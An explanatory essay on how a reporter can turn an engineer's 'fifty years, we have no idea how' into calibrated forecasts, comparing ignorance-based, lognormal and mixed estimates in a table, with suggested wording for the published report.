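Suppose in 2026 a reporter asks an engineer named Ines when somebody will build a certain machine, and she says "fifty years, we have no idea how". The reporter could just print 2076, but he also asks how likely she thinks the machine is to be built by 2036, what is missing, and whether she would recognise a sign that it was close.

Ines might say that she gives it about 15%, can't tell what is missing, and thinks somebody could be close without her knowing. These answers fit a forecast made in ignorance. If her median, M, is fifty years, the formula t/(t + M) gives a 10% chance by about 2032, 50% by 2076 and 90% by about 2476.

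She might instead explain that "no idea how" was an exaggeration. She can name the three problems that stand in the way, and researchers have to solve them one after another. She is 80% sure that her estimate of fifty years is right to within a factor of 1.5. A lognormal forecast then gives a 10% chance by 2059, 50% by 2076 and 90% by 2101, with practically no chance by 2036.

Before printing that, the reporter should ask how sure she is that nobody can get round the three problems. Say she gives a 10% chance that somebody can, and has no idea how long that would take. Combining the two forecasts, with 90% of the weight on the known problems and 10% on ignorance, gives the last row:

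| What Ines means | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know what is missing | 2032 | 2076 | 2476 | 17% |
| She knows the obstacles | 2059 | 2076 | 2101 | Practically nil |
| She knows them, but somebody may get round them | 2057 | 2076 | 2106 | 1.7% |

All three rows assume that the machine will be built eventually. If Ines in the first row gave "never" a 10% chance, and meant fifty years only if somebody succeeds, her overall median would move to the late 2080s. She would also have no 90% date, because her probability would approach 90% without reaching it.

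The reporter should also ask how long people have been trying. If they began only twenty years ago, a forecast based only on that record would have a median of 2046 and give a 33% chance by 2036. Ines would then need a reason for saying fifty years, perhaps that similar machines have taken longer.

If she doesn't know what is missing, the report should print:

> Ines doesn't know how anyone will build the machine. She thinks there is about a one in six chance that someone will build it by 2036 and an even chance by 2076, and that it could take centuries.

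If she knows the obstacles, it should print:

> Ines expects the machine in about 2076, probably between 2057 and 2106, because researchers must first solve three problems she names. She gives it about a 2% chance by 2036 because somebody might find a way around them.

The reporter should check the wording with her, since the formulas supplied some of these numbers and she may not believe them.

Ines could also say that she has no idea what is missing *and* that the chance by 2036 is below 1%. The reporter shouldn't replace her figure with 17%, because she may know something she finds hard to put into words. He should ask once more what rules out the next ten years. If she still can't say, he should print that too:

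> Ines thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the machine will exist by 2036. She doesn't know how anyone will build it, and couldn't say what would stop them from building it sooner.
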